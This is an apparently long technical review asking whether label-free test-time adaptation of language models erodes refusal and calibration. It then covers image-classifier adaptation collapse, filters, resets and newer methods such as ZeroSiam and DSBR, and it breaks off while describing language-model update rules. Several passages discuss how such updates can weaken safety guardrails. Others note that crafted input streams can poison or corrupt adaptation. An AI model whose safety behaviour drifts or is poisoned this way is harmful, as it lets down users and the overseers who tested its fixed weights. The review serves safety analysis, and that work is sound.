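# Does unsupervised test-time adaptation erode refusal and safety behaviour?

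## What test-time adaptation is and which behaviours it could damage

Test-time adaptation means changing a trained model's weights while the model is in use, by training it on the inputs it receives. The weights are the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Some researchers call the practice test-time training or test-time learning. It has a longer history in image classification, but since 2025 a growing number of researchers have tried it on language models, mostly to improve reasoning, handle very long documents or fit a model to a specialist field. The weights also determine how readily a language model refuses dangerous requests and admits doubt, so an update meant to improve something else could change both behaviours.

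### Frozen weights and moving weights

Developers ordinarily train a language model, then freeze its weights (the numbers set by training) and deploy it, so every user's question runs through the same weights. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in large amounts of text. In post-training, the developer turns this predictor into an assistant that answers questions and refuses some requests. Yang, Kou and colleagues (2026) point out in *RW-TTT* that current serving software can process many requests in one batch because all of them read the same weights and none writes to them. Safety testing also depends on the weights staying fixed, because this ensures that the public uses the same model that passed the tests.

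*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, defines test-time adaptation as updating a model's weights during deployment, in response to the current query or session, without a curated offline training phase. After the first update, nobody has tested the deployed weights.

The loop is easiest to follow in the version that Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, use for long documents. Suppose the incoming text is a medical report and the model has read "The nurse gave the patient". The model predicts the next token, and the report then shows that the token was "warfarin". The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model had assigned to the true token. If that probability was 0.5 the loss is about 0.7; if it was 0.01 the loss is about 4.6. A gradient step then adjusts the weights:

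$$W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta \, \nabla \ell_t(W_{t-1})$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the loss on token $t$, $\nabla \ell_t$ is the direction in weight space in which that loss rises fastest, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, a small number that sets the step size. Subtracting the gradient makes "warfarin" a little more probable in that position. The model predicts the next token with $W_t$, then updates its weights again.

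In practice, Tandon and colleagues take one gradient step per thousand tokens, because the gradient from a single token is erratic. They update only the MLP layers (which process each token position separately) in the last quarter of the network, and they keep the attention layers fixed because updating them made training unstable. They also give each updated block a second MLP layer that never changes, which is meant to preserve knowledge from pre-training rather than refusal behaviour.

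This loop is label-free, meaning it uses only the inputs and the model's own outputs, with no correct answers, human ratings or outside checker. Input-perplexity learning takes its signal from the input, by training a language model to better predict the text of the incoming prompt. Other methods take it from the output, by treating the model's own answer, called a pseudo-label, as if it were correct. *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Khattar, Rashid and colleagues, 2026) describes test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), in which the model samples many answers to one question (64 in that paper). The most common answer becomes the pseudo-label, and a gradient step makes the answers that match it more probable. If 40 of the 64 answers are "12", those 40 are rewarded, even when the right answer is 15.

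Updates also differ in how long they last. With episodic updates, the model takes a few gradient steps on the query or on related examples, replies with the adapted weights, and then goes back to the original ones. Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, treat this reset as standard practice. Persistent updates carry over into later answers. Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, study a chat service that answers each query, trains on it, keeps the result for the next turn, and discards it when the session ends. The weights used to answer the fifth question therefore depend on the first four. Feng and colleagues also run a frozen control, which is a second session with the same user queries and the updates switched off. Without such a control, it is impossible to distinguish the effect of changed weights from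 the ordinary influence of a long conversation.

Most of these systems keep the original weights fixed and train a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter, a small set of added weights. The adapter replaces a weight matrix $W$ with $W + BA$ in the model's calculations, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices with far fewer entries. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million entries; an adapter of rank 16 for the same matrix has about 131,000, under one per cent. Deleting the adapter restores the original model exactly, so a bad update is easy to undo. But a small adapter can still have large effects. MIT's *Study could lead to LLMs that are better at complex reasoning* reports very large gains in accuracy from training very few parameters, and there is no reason to expect that only welcome changes can be made with so few.

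### What leaves the weights alone

Longer reasoning, memory systems and retrieval also make a deployed model behave differently over time, but they are not test-time adaptation. Longer reasoning adds intermediate text before the answer, a memory system puts saved notes about a user into later prompts, and retrieval software adds relevant passages from a collection of documents. All three change what the model reads. *Agentic-TTT* (Lu and Kankanhalli, 2026) places improvements of this sort in the scaffold around the model, whose parameters stay the same.

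The distinction has practical consequences. An operator can read a saved note, correct it or delete it, and the note has no effect on a conversation that does not include it. A weight update is not legible in that way, and an update made on one subject can alter answers on another. (Frozen weights are no guarantee of safety either, since a cleverly built conversation can talk a frozen model out of a refusal.)

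Weight updates are also an unreliable way to make a model remember things. In *Beyond Perplexity*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models of three sizes on invented facts, taking one step per fact with a LoRA adapter. The loss fell on both the facts and the correct answers to questions about them, but the models recalled none of the facts when they had to answer such questions in their own words. An operator who mainly wants an assistant to remember its users should try a memory system first.

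### Refusal and calibration as trained, conditional behaviours

After pre-training, a model continues text but has no settled policy of declining harmful requests. Developers add one in post-training. They may collect human ratings of answers and train the model towards the better-rated ones, have the model criticise its own drafts against written principles, or train it directly on pairs of better and worse answers. In OpenAI's account of the method behind GPT-5, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), developers first fine-tune the model to reason about the text of the safety policy. They then apply reinforcement learning with a reward that penalises unsafe output in proportion to its severity and includes a term for helpfulness. The reward needs both parts because a model trained on the penalty alone could score very well by refusing everything.

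Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Of the answers that a calibrated model gives with 80% confidence, about 80% are correct. Pre-training already pushes in this direction for next-token probabilities, because the logarithmic loss is lowest when the stated probabilities equal the true frequencies. Whether an assistant *says* that it is unsure depends much more on post-training. One simple reward gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and $-c$ for a wrong answer. If the model has probability $p$ of being right, answering earns on average $p - c(1-p)$, which is above zero only when

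$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

With $c = 3$, the model maximizes its expected reward by answering when it is more than 75% likely to be right and abstaining otherwise. Computing this reward requires knowing which answers were correct.

Both behaviours are conditional. Whether the model should refuse a request, or be sure of an answer, depends on the case, and a few words may be the only difference between two cases that call for different behaviour. Khattar and colleagues say that a model given a mixed stream of prompts should refuse the harmful requests and still complete the harmless reasoning problems. A single refusal rate is therefore close to meaningless. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports both the rate of harmless responses to harmful requests and the rate of over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests. The two rates can rise together. On cyber-related coding tests, Anthropic found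 that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also over-refused more often.

Some refusals in a product come from separate filters rather than the model. Anthropic, for example, runs Claude Fable 5.1 alongside classifiers that block certain requests. Adapting the model would not change the classifiers' weights, so the product could still block some requests even if the model stopped refusing them.

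### Why an update could damage them

The update rule is the loss or reward, together with the set of weights, by which the model changes itself. For input-perplexity learning on a prompt of $n$ tokens, the loss to minimise is

$$L(W) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_W(x_i \mid x_{<i}),$$

and for TTRL the quantity to maximise is the probability that a sampled answer $y$ matches the majority answer $\hat{y}$. Neither expression contains a term for whether a request is harmful, and neither contains a term for whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy. The rule treats a prompt about whittling spoons and a prompt about nerve agents identically. In post-training, a slip in refusal cost the model reward and the next steps corrected it. During label-free adaptation nothing corrects it.

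A missing term does not imply that the behaviour must get worse. For a small update $\Delta W$, the log-probability of a given refusal $y$ to a request $q$ changes by approximately

$$\langle \Delta W, \; \nabla_W \log p_W(y \mid q) \rangle,$$

the inner product of the update with the direction that would make the refusal more probable. Feng and colleagues use the same first-order expansion for a model's replies in general. If the two directions agree, refusal grows stronger; if they oppose each other, it weakens; if they are unrelated, it hardly moves. The rule leaves the sign open. So the worry, stated precisely, is that refusal and calibration may drift in either direction, by an amount that nothing in the rule limits. The extreme case is collapse, familiar from image classifiers, in which an adapting model gives nearly the same output whatever the input.

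Studies of ordinary fine-tuning give reason to worry that test-time adaptation could erode safety behaviour. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, report that fine-tuning even on harmless data often compromises refusal and truthfulness. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) compares three common training methods across 15 aspects of behaviour and finds uneven drift, with safety, factuality and controllability often among the most affected. But those methods train offline on examples or checkable rewards, whereas test-time adaptation takes a few label-free steps on a user's prompt. The results are therefore a good reason to test adapted models, but they can't replace those tests.

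### Who adapts language models this way

So far, test-time adaptation is used mostly by researchers. In a July 2026 survey, Chen and colleagues counted 87 papers on test-time training and described the topic as growing fast. The most developed use is in long-context models. In *In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026), Feng, Luo and colleagues at ByteDance and Peking University add test-time training to existing language models by letting one matrix in each MLP block change during use. In *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026), Ouyang, Cai and Hu apply a similar method to four released models of up to 8 billion parameters and gain 2.9 to 4.1 points on a long-context benchmark. Test-time training is also used in agents, which are systems in which a model chooses its own actions step by step. Lu and Kankanhalli built an agent that decides for each query whether to answer with the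 frozen model, load an adapter from its library or train a new one. The library persists between queries.

Such models are awkward to serve because the usual batching fails when each request has its own changing weights. Yang and colleagues measured a total of about 30 tokens per second when they served eight streams one after another on a single GPU. Their purpose-built software raised this to about 275.

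No well-known public product makes label-free weight updates using what its users type. Companies seldom publish the details of their serving systems, so this is only weak evidence that none exists. The closest public system is Composer, the coding model of the software company Cursor. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a process that turns users' reactions into rewards and can release new weights as often as every five hours. Those reactions are a form of human feedback, so the process is not label-free. Customers can also build an adaptation loop themselves, as Antonelli and colleagues did through a commercial fine-tuning service.

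### The decision for an operator

Someone who runs a deployed model has to decide first whether to let it adapt at all, and the benefits are uncertain. Lu and Kankanhalli tested several adaptation rules on a set of questions they had enriched with cases where adaptation helps. One rule, SEAL, trains on documents supplied with the query. When applied to every question, it raised the score on questions about a passage from 0.04 to about 0.47 but cut the mathematics score from 0.53 to 0.16, and its overall score was slightly below the frozen model's.

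An operator who still decides to adapt the model must choose an update rule, including the signal it uses, which weights it can change and how long the changes last. They must then check refusal, over-refusal and calibration against a frozen control, and add safeguards for updates that go wrong. Checking is harder than for an ordinary release. Cursor, for example, runs each new version of Composer through a suite of tests and deploys it only if the results are good. An adapter that changes after every message leaves no time for this, so the operator has to test beforehand on text streams that resemble real ones, or keep testing copies of the adapted model while it runs.

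## Image classifiers: why label-free adaptation collapses and what stabilises it

Researchers have been testing adaptive image classifiers on long streams of inputs for several years. A classifier assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list, so its mistakes are easy to count. This is why most of what we know about label-free updates over thousands of steps comes from classifying images, such as foggy photographs of animals and slides of breast tissue, and little comes from chatbots.

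Researchers developed label-free adaptation to handle distribution shift, a mismatch between the inputs a model receives in use and those in its training data. A network that recognises dogs in clear photographs does much worse in fog or through a dirty lens. Labelling new photographs for every such condition costs too much, so researchers looked for ways to adapt the network using only the unlabelled photographs.

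### The main update rules

Yu Sun and colleagues introduced test-time training in 2020, using rotation prediction as a task that needs no labels. During the original training, software rotates each picture, and the network learns both to name the object and to predict the rotation. The two tasks share early layers but have separate later ones. When a test picture arrives, the software rotates it too and updates the shared layers with gradient steps on the rotation loss before the network names the object. The hope is that layers adjusted to predict rotation in fog will also be better at recognising dogs in fog. The method doesn't suit a network that has already been trained without the rotation task. It is also slow. Niu, Wu and colleagues needed 3,600 seconds to process 50,000 pictures this way on one GPU (*Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, 2023).

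A much cheaper rule works on the normalisation layers, which keep the values inside a network in a steady range. A batch normalisation layer turns each internal value $x$ into

$$y = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of that value, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are trained weights. Ordinarily $\mu$ and $\sigma$ come from the training data. Fog lowers the contrast of a picture and shifts both, so the rule recomputes them from the current batch of test pictures. There is no loss and no gradient step.

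Dequan Wang and colleagues added a loss in 2021. Their method, Tent, is the standard form of entropy minimisation, an update rule that makes a model's predictions more confident. If the network gives class $c$ the probability $p_c$, the loss is the entropy

$$H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c .$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and greatest when every class has the same share (about 6.9 for a thousand classes). Tent recomputes $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from the batch, averages the entropy over the batch's pictures, and takes a gradient step that changes only $\gamma$ and $\beta$. These make up less than one per cent of the network's weights, and the rest, including the final layer that separates the classes, stay fixed. Tent took 110 seconds on Niu and colleagues' 50,000 pictures.

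CoTTA, which Qin Wang and colleagues published in 2022, uses pseudo-labels and two copies of the network. The teacher copy predicts a class for each picture, and the student copy takes a gradient step towards that prediction. The teacher's weights then move a little way towards the student's:

$$\theta_{\text{teacher}} \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{student}}.$$

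With $\alpha = 0.999$, each step moves the teacher a thousandth of the way towards the student, so one bad batch barely changes the pseudo-labels. At every step CoTTA also restores a random 0.1% of the weights to their original values. *Uniformity First* (Adachi, Yamaguchi and Hamagami, 2025) uses a slowly averaged teacher for CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. It averages the weights of a LoRA adapter instead of the whole network.

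### What an entropy step reinforces

It is easy to work out exactly what Tent's loss does when there are only two classes, A and B. Let $p$ be the probability of A and let $z = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$ be its logit, which is positive when the network favours A and negative when it favours B. The slope of the entropy is

$$\frac{dH}{dz} = \frac{dH}{dp}\cdot\frac{dp}{dz} = -z\,p(1-p).$$

Gradient descent moves $z$ against the slope, so it always moves $z$ further from zero. If the network gives a picture a 60% probability of being A, the logit is about 0.41 and the slope is about −0.10, so the step makes A more probable. This happens whether the picture shows A or B, because the formula doesn't include the true class. If a label were available, the usual training loss would have a slope of −0.4 when A was right and +0.6 when A was wrong, so the step would strongly correct a wrong guess. Confirmation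 bias occurs when training a model on its own wrong pseudo-labels strengthens its errors. Entropy minimisation has the same effect without using explicit pseudo-labels.

For one picture alone this would do no harm to accuracy, since the answer stays the same and only the confidence changes. The trouble comes from weights that many pictures share. Suppose that five pictures share one bias term $b$, which adds to every logit and starts at zero. Three pictures have $z = +1$ and two have $z = -1$, so the network is 73% sure of each answer. A descent step on the average entropy changes $b$ in proportion to

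$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} (z_i+b)\,p_i(1-p_i).$$

At the start, each picture contributes 0.197 to the sum, three with a plus sign and two with a minus, so the average is 0.039 and $b$ rises. When $b$ reaches 0.5, the majority pictures are at 1.5 and the minority pictures at −0.5. Each majority picture now pushes $b$ up by 0.224 and each minority picture pushes it down by only 0.118, so the average push has more than doubled to 0.087. With a learning rate of 1, $b$ passes 1 at the fourteenth step, and both minority pictures cross the boundary into class A. After that, all five push $b$ up. By the time $b$ reaches 3, the average entropy has fallen from 0.58 to 0.20, which looks like success, but if the original five answers were right, accuracy has dropped from 100% to 60%.

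Entropy minimisation can be ruinous when the two groups start close together but quite safe when they start far apart. If the same pictures start at $+3$ and $-3$, where the network is 95% confident about each, $b$ settles at about 0.36 and no picture changes class. A picture pushes $b$ hardest when the network is about 82% confident about it, and the push fades as confidence approaches 100%. A very confident majority therefore pushes $b$ only weakly, while the minority pushes back harder as the network becomes less confident about it.

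Tent adjusts $\gamma$ and $\beta$ inside the network rather than a single bias like $b$, but every picture passes through the same $\gamma$ and $\beta$, so updates driven by one group of pictures can shift the predictions for another in a similar way. A network can also reduce entropy by scaling up all its logits, which is one reason adapted classifiers tend to be overconfident. For example, doubling a logit of 1 raises the confidence from 73% to 88% without changing the answer.

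### Collapse in practice

Most experiments on collapse use ImageNet-C, a benchmark that applies 15 kinds of artificial damage, such as noise, blur, snow and fog, at five levels of severity to 50,000 photographs from a thousand classes. Niu and colleagues ran Tent at the highest level on three networks: a ResNet-50 (a common convolutional network) with batch normalisation, a ResNet-50 with group normalisation, and a vision transformer (ViT) with layer normalisation. Group and layer normalisation compute their averages within a single picture, so the rest of the batch does not affect them. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Random guessing would score 0.1.

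| | ResNet-50, batch norm | ResNet-50, group norm | ViT, layer norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 18.0 | 30.6 | 29.9 |
| Tent, one picture at a time | 0.1 | 21.5 | 47.7 |
| Tent, 15 kinds of damage mixed | 2.3 | 13.4 | 16.5 |
| Tent, pictures sorted by class | 2.1 | 22.0 | 47.3 |

Batch normalisation does worst because its averages come from the batch. If the pictures arrive sorted by class, the batch mean is the mean of one class, and subtracting it removes much of what identifies that class. If the batch mixes snow with motion blur, the mean fits neither. The other two networks avoid this problem but can still collapse. Average accuracy also hides some of the damage. With sorted pictures, Tent raised the ViT's accuracy in fog from 47.4% to 69.3% but cut it under shot noise (a grainy speckle) from 6.7% to 1.4%. The severity of the corruption also matters a great deal. On the mixed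 stream at level 3, the ViT's accuracy rose from 53.8% to 70.2%.

To study how collapse unfolds, Niu and colleagues recorded each prediction and gradient size while Tent adapted the group-normalised network to noisy pictures. At severity 3 the gradients stayed in a steady range and the network kept working. At severity 5 the gradients suddenly grew, the predictions converged on one class, and the gradients then shrank almost to nothing. Niu and colleagues attribute the collapse to a minority of noisy pictures with unusually large gradients. *REALM* (Seto, Theobald and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar collapse in a smaller network that adapted to one picture at a time. A few early pictures had a high loss, and soon after, the network gave every picture the same label.

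The final shrinkage of the gradient makes collapse hard to escape. A collapsed network has almost no entropy left, so the loss produces almost no gradient that could reverse the collapse. The gradient also shrinks in the five-picture example once every answer is confident.

Collapse can also be slow. Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, built a benchmark of 7.5 million pictures per run, in which one kind of damage gradually fades into another, as when fog turns to rain. That is ten times the length of the usual long test. They made an easy, a medium and a hard version and ran each one nine times with different orders and speeds. Alongside the published methods they tested a deliberately simple one of their own, RDumb, which minimises entropy and puts the original weights back every 1,000 steps. These are the average accuracies of a ResNet-50 with batch normalisation, in per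 cent:

| | Usual long test (750,000 pictures) | Easy (7.5 million) | Medium (7.5 million) | Hard (7.5 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Recomputed $\mu$ and $\sigma$ only | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| EATA without its weight penalty | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
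| RDumb | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

EATA combines filters with a penalty on changing important weights. Without the penalty, it performs slightly better than the full method on the shorter stream but is nearly useless on the medium and hard versions of the longer one. CoTTA, which was designed for continual use, looks fine at 750,000 images but ends below the frozen model at 7.5 million. A test that is too short can therefore lead to choosing the wrong method. Recomputing $\mu$ and $\sigma$, which requires no gradients, never did worse than leaving the network frozen.

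Press and colleagues also looked for a warning sign. Entropy minimisation makes the weights grow in both their theoretical model and a real network, but the explosive growth came only after accuracy had already collapsed, so monitoring the size of the weights would not have warned an operator in time.

### Merged classes before the first update

Large gradients accompany collapse, but they don't explain why only some kinds of damage lead to it. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues, 2026) traces the difference to the state of the network before adaptation begins. A network represents each picture as a point in a space of features, and a fixed boundary in that space separates the classes. After ordinary training, each class forms its own cluster. Distribution shift moves the clusters but not the boundary, so part of one cluster can end up on the wrong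 side and merge with its neighbour. The network then predicts some classes far too often. Entropy minimisation tightens all clusters, including merged ones.

They tested this on slides of breast tissue from five hospitals, which use different stains and scanners. A network trained at one hospital had to classify small patches as normal or tumour. About half the patches at every hospital in the example were normal. At one new hospital, the network called 62.8% of patches normal before any update and 52.4% after entropy minimisation, so adaptation brought the share closer to the truth. At another, it called 85.0% normal before the updates and 100% after them. Every tumour patch got the label "normal". ImageNet-C gave the same pattern. In dense fog, the frozen network already labelled 25.5% of the pictures "geyser", a class that made up 0.2% of them, and after adaptation the share was 99.3%.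 (A geyser does look rather like fog.)

Four before-and-after comparisons can't establish how much bias is too much, or that bias is the cause. In *Adapt in the Wild*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025) report an experiment that provides better evidence on the cause. They tracked two properties of the features during adaptation, redundancy and inequity. Redundancy measures how strongly the features correlate with one another. To measure inequity, the network classifies the average of the features in a batch. An unbiased network should find every class equally likely, and inequity is the distance from that result. Both quantities were higher from the outset when the damage was more severe, and inequity grew at an increasing rate in the early steps of runs that later collapsed.

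They then took a few gradient steps to lower redundancy and inequity before starting Tent on the group-normalised ResNet-50. On sorted pictures with heavy noise, Tent scored 2.6% without these steps, 5.1% after two, 16.3% after four and 33.5% after six. Tent was the same each time, so the starting state of the features must account for most of the difference. This agrees with the five-picture example, in which the distance between the groups decided whether the minority survived. Inequity can also be computed without labels, which makes it a more promising warning sign than the size of the weights.

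### Filters, flat minima, penalties and resets

If a few bad pictures cause the collapse, one remedy is to leave them out. Niu and colleagues skipped any picture whose entropy was above 40% of the maximum. They chose entropy because it has a known range, whereas the usual gradient size differs between networks and kinds of image damage, so they could not set a general limit on it. Clipping large gradients had the same drawback, since a low limit stopped the network from learning much and a high one let it collapse. On sorted pictures, filtering by entropy raised accuracy from 24.6% to 31.7% for the group-normalised network and from 47.6% to 53.1% for the ViT.

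A confident mistake passes the filter. In the five-picture example all the pictures have the same entropy, so no threshold could separate the minority from the majority. EATA even gives more weight to confident pictures. It multiplies the loss of each picture below the threshold $E_0$ by

$$\exp(E_0 - H),$$

which, for a thousand classes, reaches almost 16 as the entropy $H$ approaches zero (although the gradient is small by then). It adds a second filter that skips pictures whose predictions resemble the running average, so that a frequent class cannot fill every update. The table above shows how badly these two filters fare on long streams without the weight penalty. Seto and colleagues raise a further objection. Skipping uncertain pictures leaves few to learn from at the start, when the shift is new and nearly everything is uncertain, so adaptation is slow, depends on the order of the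 pictures and may favour some classes.

SAR, the method that Niu and colleagues built around their filter, adds a search for flat minima. A minimum is flat if small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. Instead of minimising the entropy at the current weights $W$, SAR minimises the worst entropy within a small distance $\rho$ of them:

$$\min_W \; \max_{\|\epsilon\| \le \rho} H(W+\epsilon).$$

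SAR computes the gradient, takes a trial step uphill to nearby weights with higher entropy, computes the gradient again there and applies this second gradient to the original weights. This steers the network towards flat regions, where one large, misguided update does less harm. Adding this step raised the group-normalised network's accuracy on sorted pictures from 31.7% to 37.0%. It did not prevent the ViT from failing under snow and frost, so SAR also tracks a running average of the entropy and restores the original weights when that average falls low enough to suggest collapse. With the reset, the ViT's average accuracy rose from 54.5% to 58.2%.

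SAR can still reduce accuracy. On images sorted by class, the group-normalised network reached 7.1% accuracy under elastic distortion with SAR, against 18.7% when frozen. In their 2025 paper, Niu and colleagues ran SAR on all 15 kinds of corruption in sequence, with images sorted by class and no scheduled resets. Accuracy averaged 27.4%, against 30.6% for the frozen network.

EATA's penalty takes a different approach and limits how far important weights may move. To the entropy loss it adds a term of the form

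$$\lambda \sum_i \omega_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{0})^2,$$

where $\theta_i^0$ is the original value of weight $i$, $\omega_i$ estimates how much the original predictions depend on it, and $\lambda$ sets the overall strength. Estimating $\omega_i$ takes about 2,000 pictures that resemble the training data, which an operator may not have. The penalty makes an enormous difference on Press and colleagues' medium stream, where it raises accuracy from 1.1% to 35.4%. But it also slows useful adaptation, and it depends on the network. On the same stream a ViT with EATA scored 38.5%, below the 42.0% of the frozen ViT, and a stronger penalty did not help. On the sorted stream without resets, EATA brought the ViT down from 29.9% to 15.7%.

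Periodic resets work without any theory of what goes wrong. RDumb, which resets the network every 1,000 steps, succeeds because entropy minimisation raises accuracy faster than it later lowers it. Press and colleagues found that accuracy peaked after about 12,500 images, or 200 steps, and then declined slowly, so the network spends little time catching up after each reset. The interval does not need to be exact. In a test on other kinds of image corruption, accuracy was 46.7% with a reset every 1,000 steps, 46.4% with one every 2,000 and 42.1% with one every 125.

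Scheduled resets do not prevent harm between resets. Tent collapsed on noisy pictures within a single set of 50,000, or fewer than 800 steps of 64 pictures each. On the hard stream, RDumb left one type of transformer at 8.0% accuracy, slightly below its frozen accuracy of 9.3%. Episodic updates avoid the problem by resetting after every picture. MEMO, an episodic method that minimises entropy over 64 altered copies of each picture, never did worse on average than the frozen model in Niu and colleagues' tests. It raised the ViT's accuracy from 29.9% to 39.1%, but the group-normalised network's only from 30.6% to about 31%. It took 55,980 seconds to process 50,000 pictures, roughly 500 times as long as Tent.

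### Designs from 2025 and 2026

The newer methods act more directly on the two shortcuts from the worked examples, a dominant class and inflated logits. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *ZeroSiam*, insert one small trainable layer, called the predictor, between the network's features and its final layer. Each picture then gets two predictions from a single pass. The target prediction $p^r$ comes straight from the features, and the online prediction $p^o$ goes through the predictor first. The loss is

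$$L = H(p^o) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^o\,\|\,p^r) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^r\,\|\,p^o).$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two predictions agree and increases as they differ more. The design is asymmetric because the software treats $p^r$ as a constant when it computes the gradient.

With two classes, the slope for the online logit $z^o$ is

$$\frac{dL}{dz^o} = -z^r\,p^o(1-p^o) + (p^o - p^r).$$

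The predictor initially passes the features through unchanged, so the two predictions are equal, the bracket is zero and the slope is the same as Tent's. As the online prediction becomes more confident, the bracket grows and counteracts the increase. If the target stays at 73%, the two terms balance when the online prediction reaches about 85%, whereas Tent would continue towards 100%. In practice the target also moves, though more slowly, because both predictions share the same features. Chen and colleagues measured the size of the logits during adaptation and found that it rose sharply under Tent, but rose slowly and levelled off under ZeroSiam.

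The loss alone does not rule out collapse. If both predictions gave the same class with certainty for every picture, all three terms would be zero, the lowest possible value. The path the network takes during training keeps it away from that state. Chen and colleagues prove this under certain assumptions, but the experiments are more persuasive. Even a predictor with fixed random weights raised the ViT's accuracy on sorted pictures from Tent's 47.3% to 60.7%, and the trainable one reached 64.1%.

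They also ran a harsh test of confirmation bias, adapting each network only on pictures it had initially misclassified, one at a time, and then measuring accuracy on the full set. Averaged over five networks, the frozen models scored 29.0%, Tent 21.7%, SAR 33.8% and ZeroSiam 52.0%. DeYO, a filter that also checks whether a prediction depends on the object's shape, ended below the frozen model in 12 of 20 combinations of network and damage. Nearly every pseudo-label started out wrong, so ZeroSiam's gain suggests that much of the benefit of adaptation comes from adjusting the features to the new conditions and rather little from confirming correct answers. In a similar test, they first fed the networks pure random noise. One filtering method's accuracy on foggy pictures then fell from 67.3% to 27.2%, while ZeroSiam's stayed at about 72%. People who control part of the stream can also design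 inputs to corrupt these methods.

Nielen and colleagues correct the class imbalance itself. Their method, DSBR, divides each picture's loss by how often the network has recently predicted that class. If $K$ is the number of classes and $\hat P(\hat y)$ the recent share of predictions for the picture's predicted class $\hat y$, the weight is

$$\frac{1}{K\,\hat P(\hat y)}.$$

In the five-picture example, this gives each majority picture a weight of 0.83 and each minority picture a weight of 1.25, so the first push on $b$ is zero. In a larger batch, pictures cross the boundary a few at a time, and the weight of those that remain increases. On the breast tissue slides, DSBR raised average accuracy from 87.4% to 96.5%, and no pair of hospitals collapsed. Tent averaged 87.9%, slightly better than no adaptation, even though it fell to chance on a substantial fraction of the pairs, so the average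 alone would not have revealed those failures.

DSBR treats an uneven spread of predictions as an error, even when the stream itself is uneven. When images arrived sorted by class, a ViT scored 42.2% with DSBR's default setting and 53.0% with plain Tent. Giving DSBR a longer memory of the class shares raised its score to 56.2%.

SAR², the 2025 extension of SAR, adds penalties on redundancy and inequity. It keeps a running average of the features for each class, so it can compute both penalties even when a batch contains only one picture. This roughly doubles the running time, to 226 seconds for 50,000 pictures. ZeroSiam takes no longer to run than Tent. The next table compares the methods on the group-normalised ResNet-50 at the highest severity, in per cent. The DSBR row uses the longer memory, and the frozen network in those experiments scored 31.4%.

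| | Sorted by class | 15 kinds of damage mixed | One picture at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 30.6 | 30.6 | 30.6 |
| SAR (2023) | 37.2 | 38.3 | 34.5 |
| SAR² (2025) | 51.7 | 43.3 | 53.8 |
| ZeroSiam (2025) | 51.6 | 40.4 | 51.8 |
| DSBR (2026) | 46.8 | 43.0 | 41.6 |

All three newer methods stay well above the frozen model on streams where Tent collapses. On the sequence of 15 kinds of damage without scheduled resets, SAR² averaged 49.3%, while SAR fell below the frozen model. No method is best everywhere. With mixed damage on a ViT, for example, DeYO scored 59.4% and ZeroSiam 57.1%. The longest of these streams has 750,000 images, and CoTTA and the unpenalised EATA still appeared stable at that length in Press and colleagues' benchmark. It would therefore be sensible to combine one of the newer methods with scheduled resets in a system that must run for months.

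ZeroSiam is also one of the few of these methods tested directly on a language model. Chen and colleagues used it to adapt Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, through a LoRA adapter while the model answered mathematics questions. Average accuracy on four sets of problems rose from 24.6% to 28.6%, compared with 25.4% for plain entropy minimisation. The largest gain, from 3.3% to 13.3%, was on a competition set of only 30 problems, so it represents three more correct answers. On a broader set of college problems, ZeroSiam raised accuracy from 25.0% to 26.3%, while plain entropy minimisation lowered it to 24.2%.

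## Choosing an update rule for a language model

Entropy minimisation, the standard rule for image classifiers, can severely degrade a language model's answers. In *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied Tent, an entropy-minimisation method, to Llama 3 8B, and its score on medical questions fell from 0.127 to 0.011. The score runs from 0 to 1 and measures overlap with the wording of a reference answer. Researchers have since built three families of rules for language models. One trains the model to predict the user's prompt, another rewards the answer the model gives most often, and the third rewards answers the model gives with confidence.

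### Learning to predict the prompt

Hu and colleagues call their own method TLM. For each prompt $x$, the software first computes the perplexity, $P(x) = e^{L(W)}$, where $L(W)$ is the average negative log-probability of the prompt's tokens. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as unsure of each token, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. The prompt then gets a weight:

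$$S(x) = \begin{cases} 0.1 \cdot P(x)/e^3 & \text{if } P(x) > e^3 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

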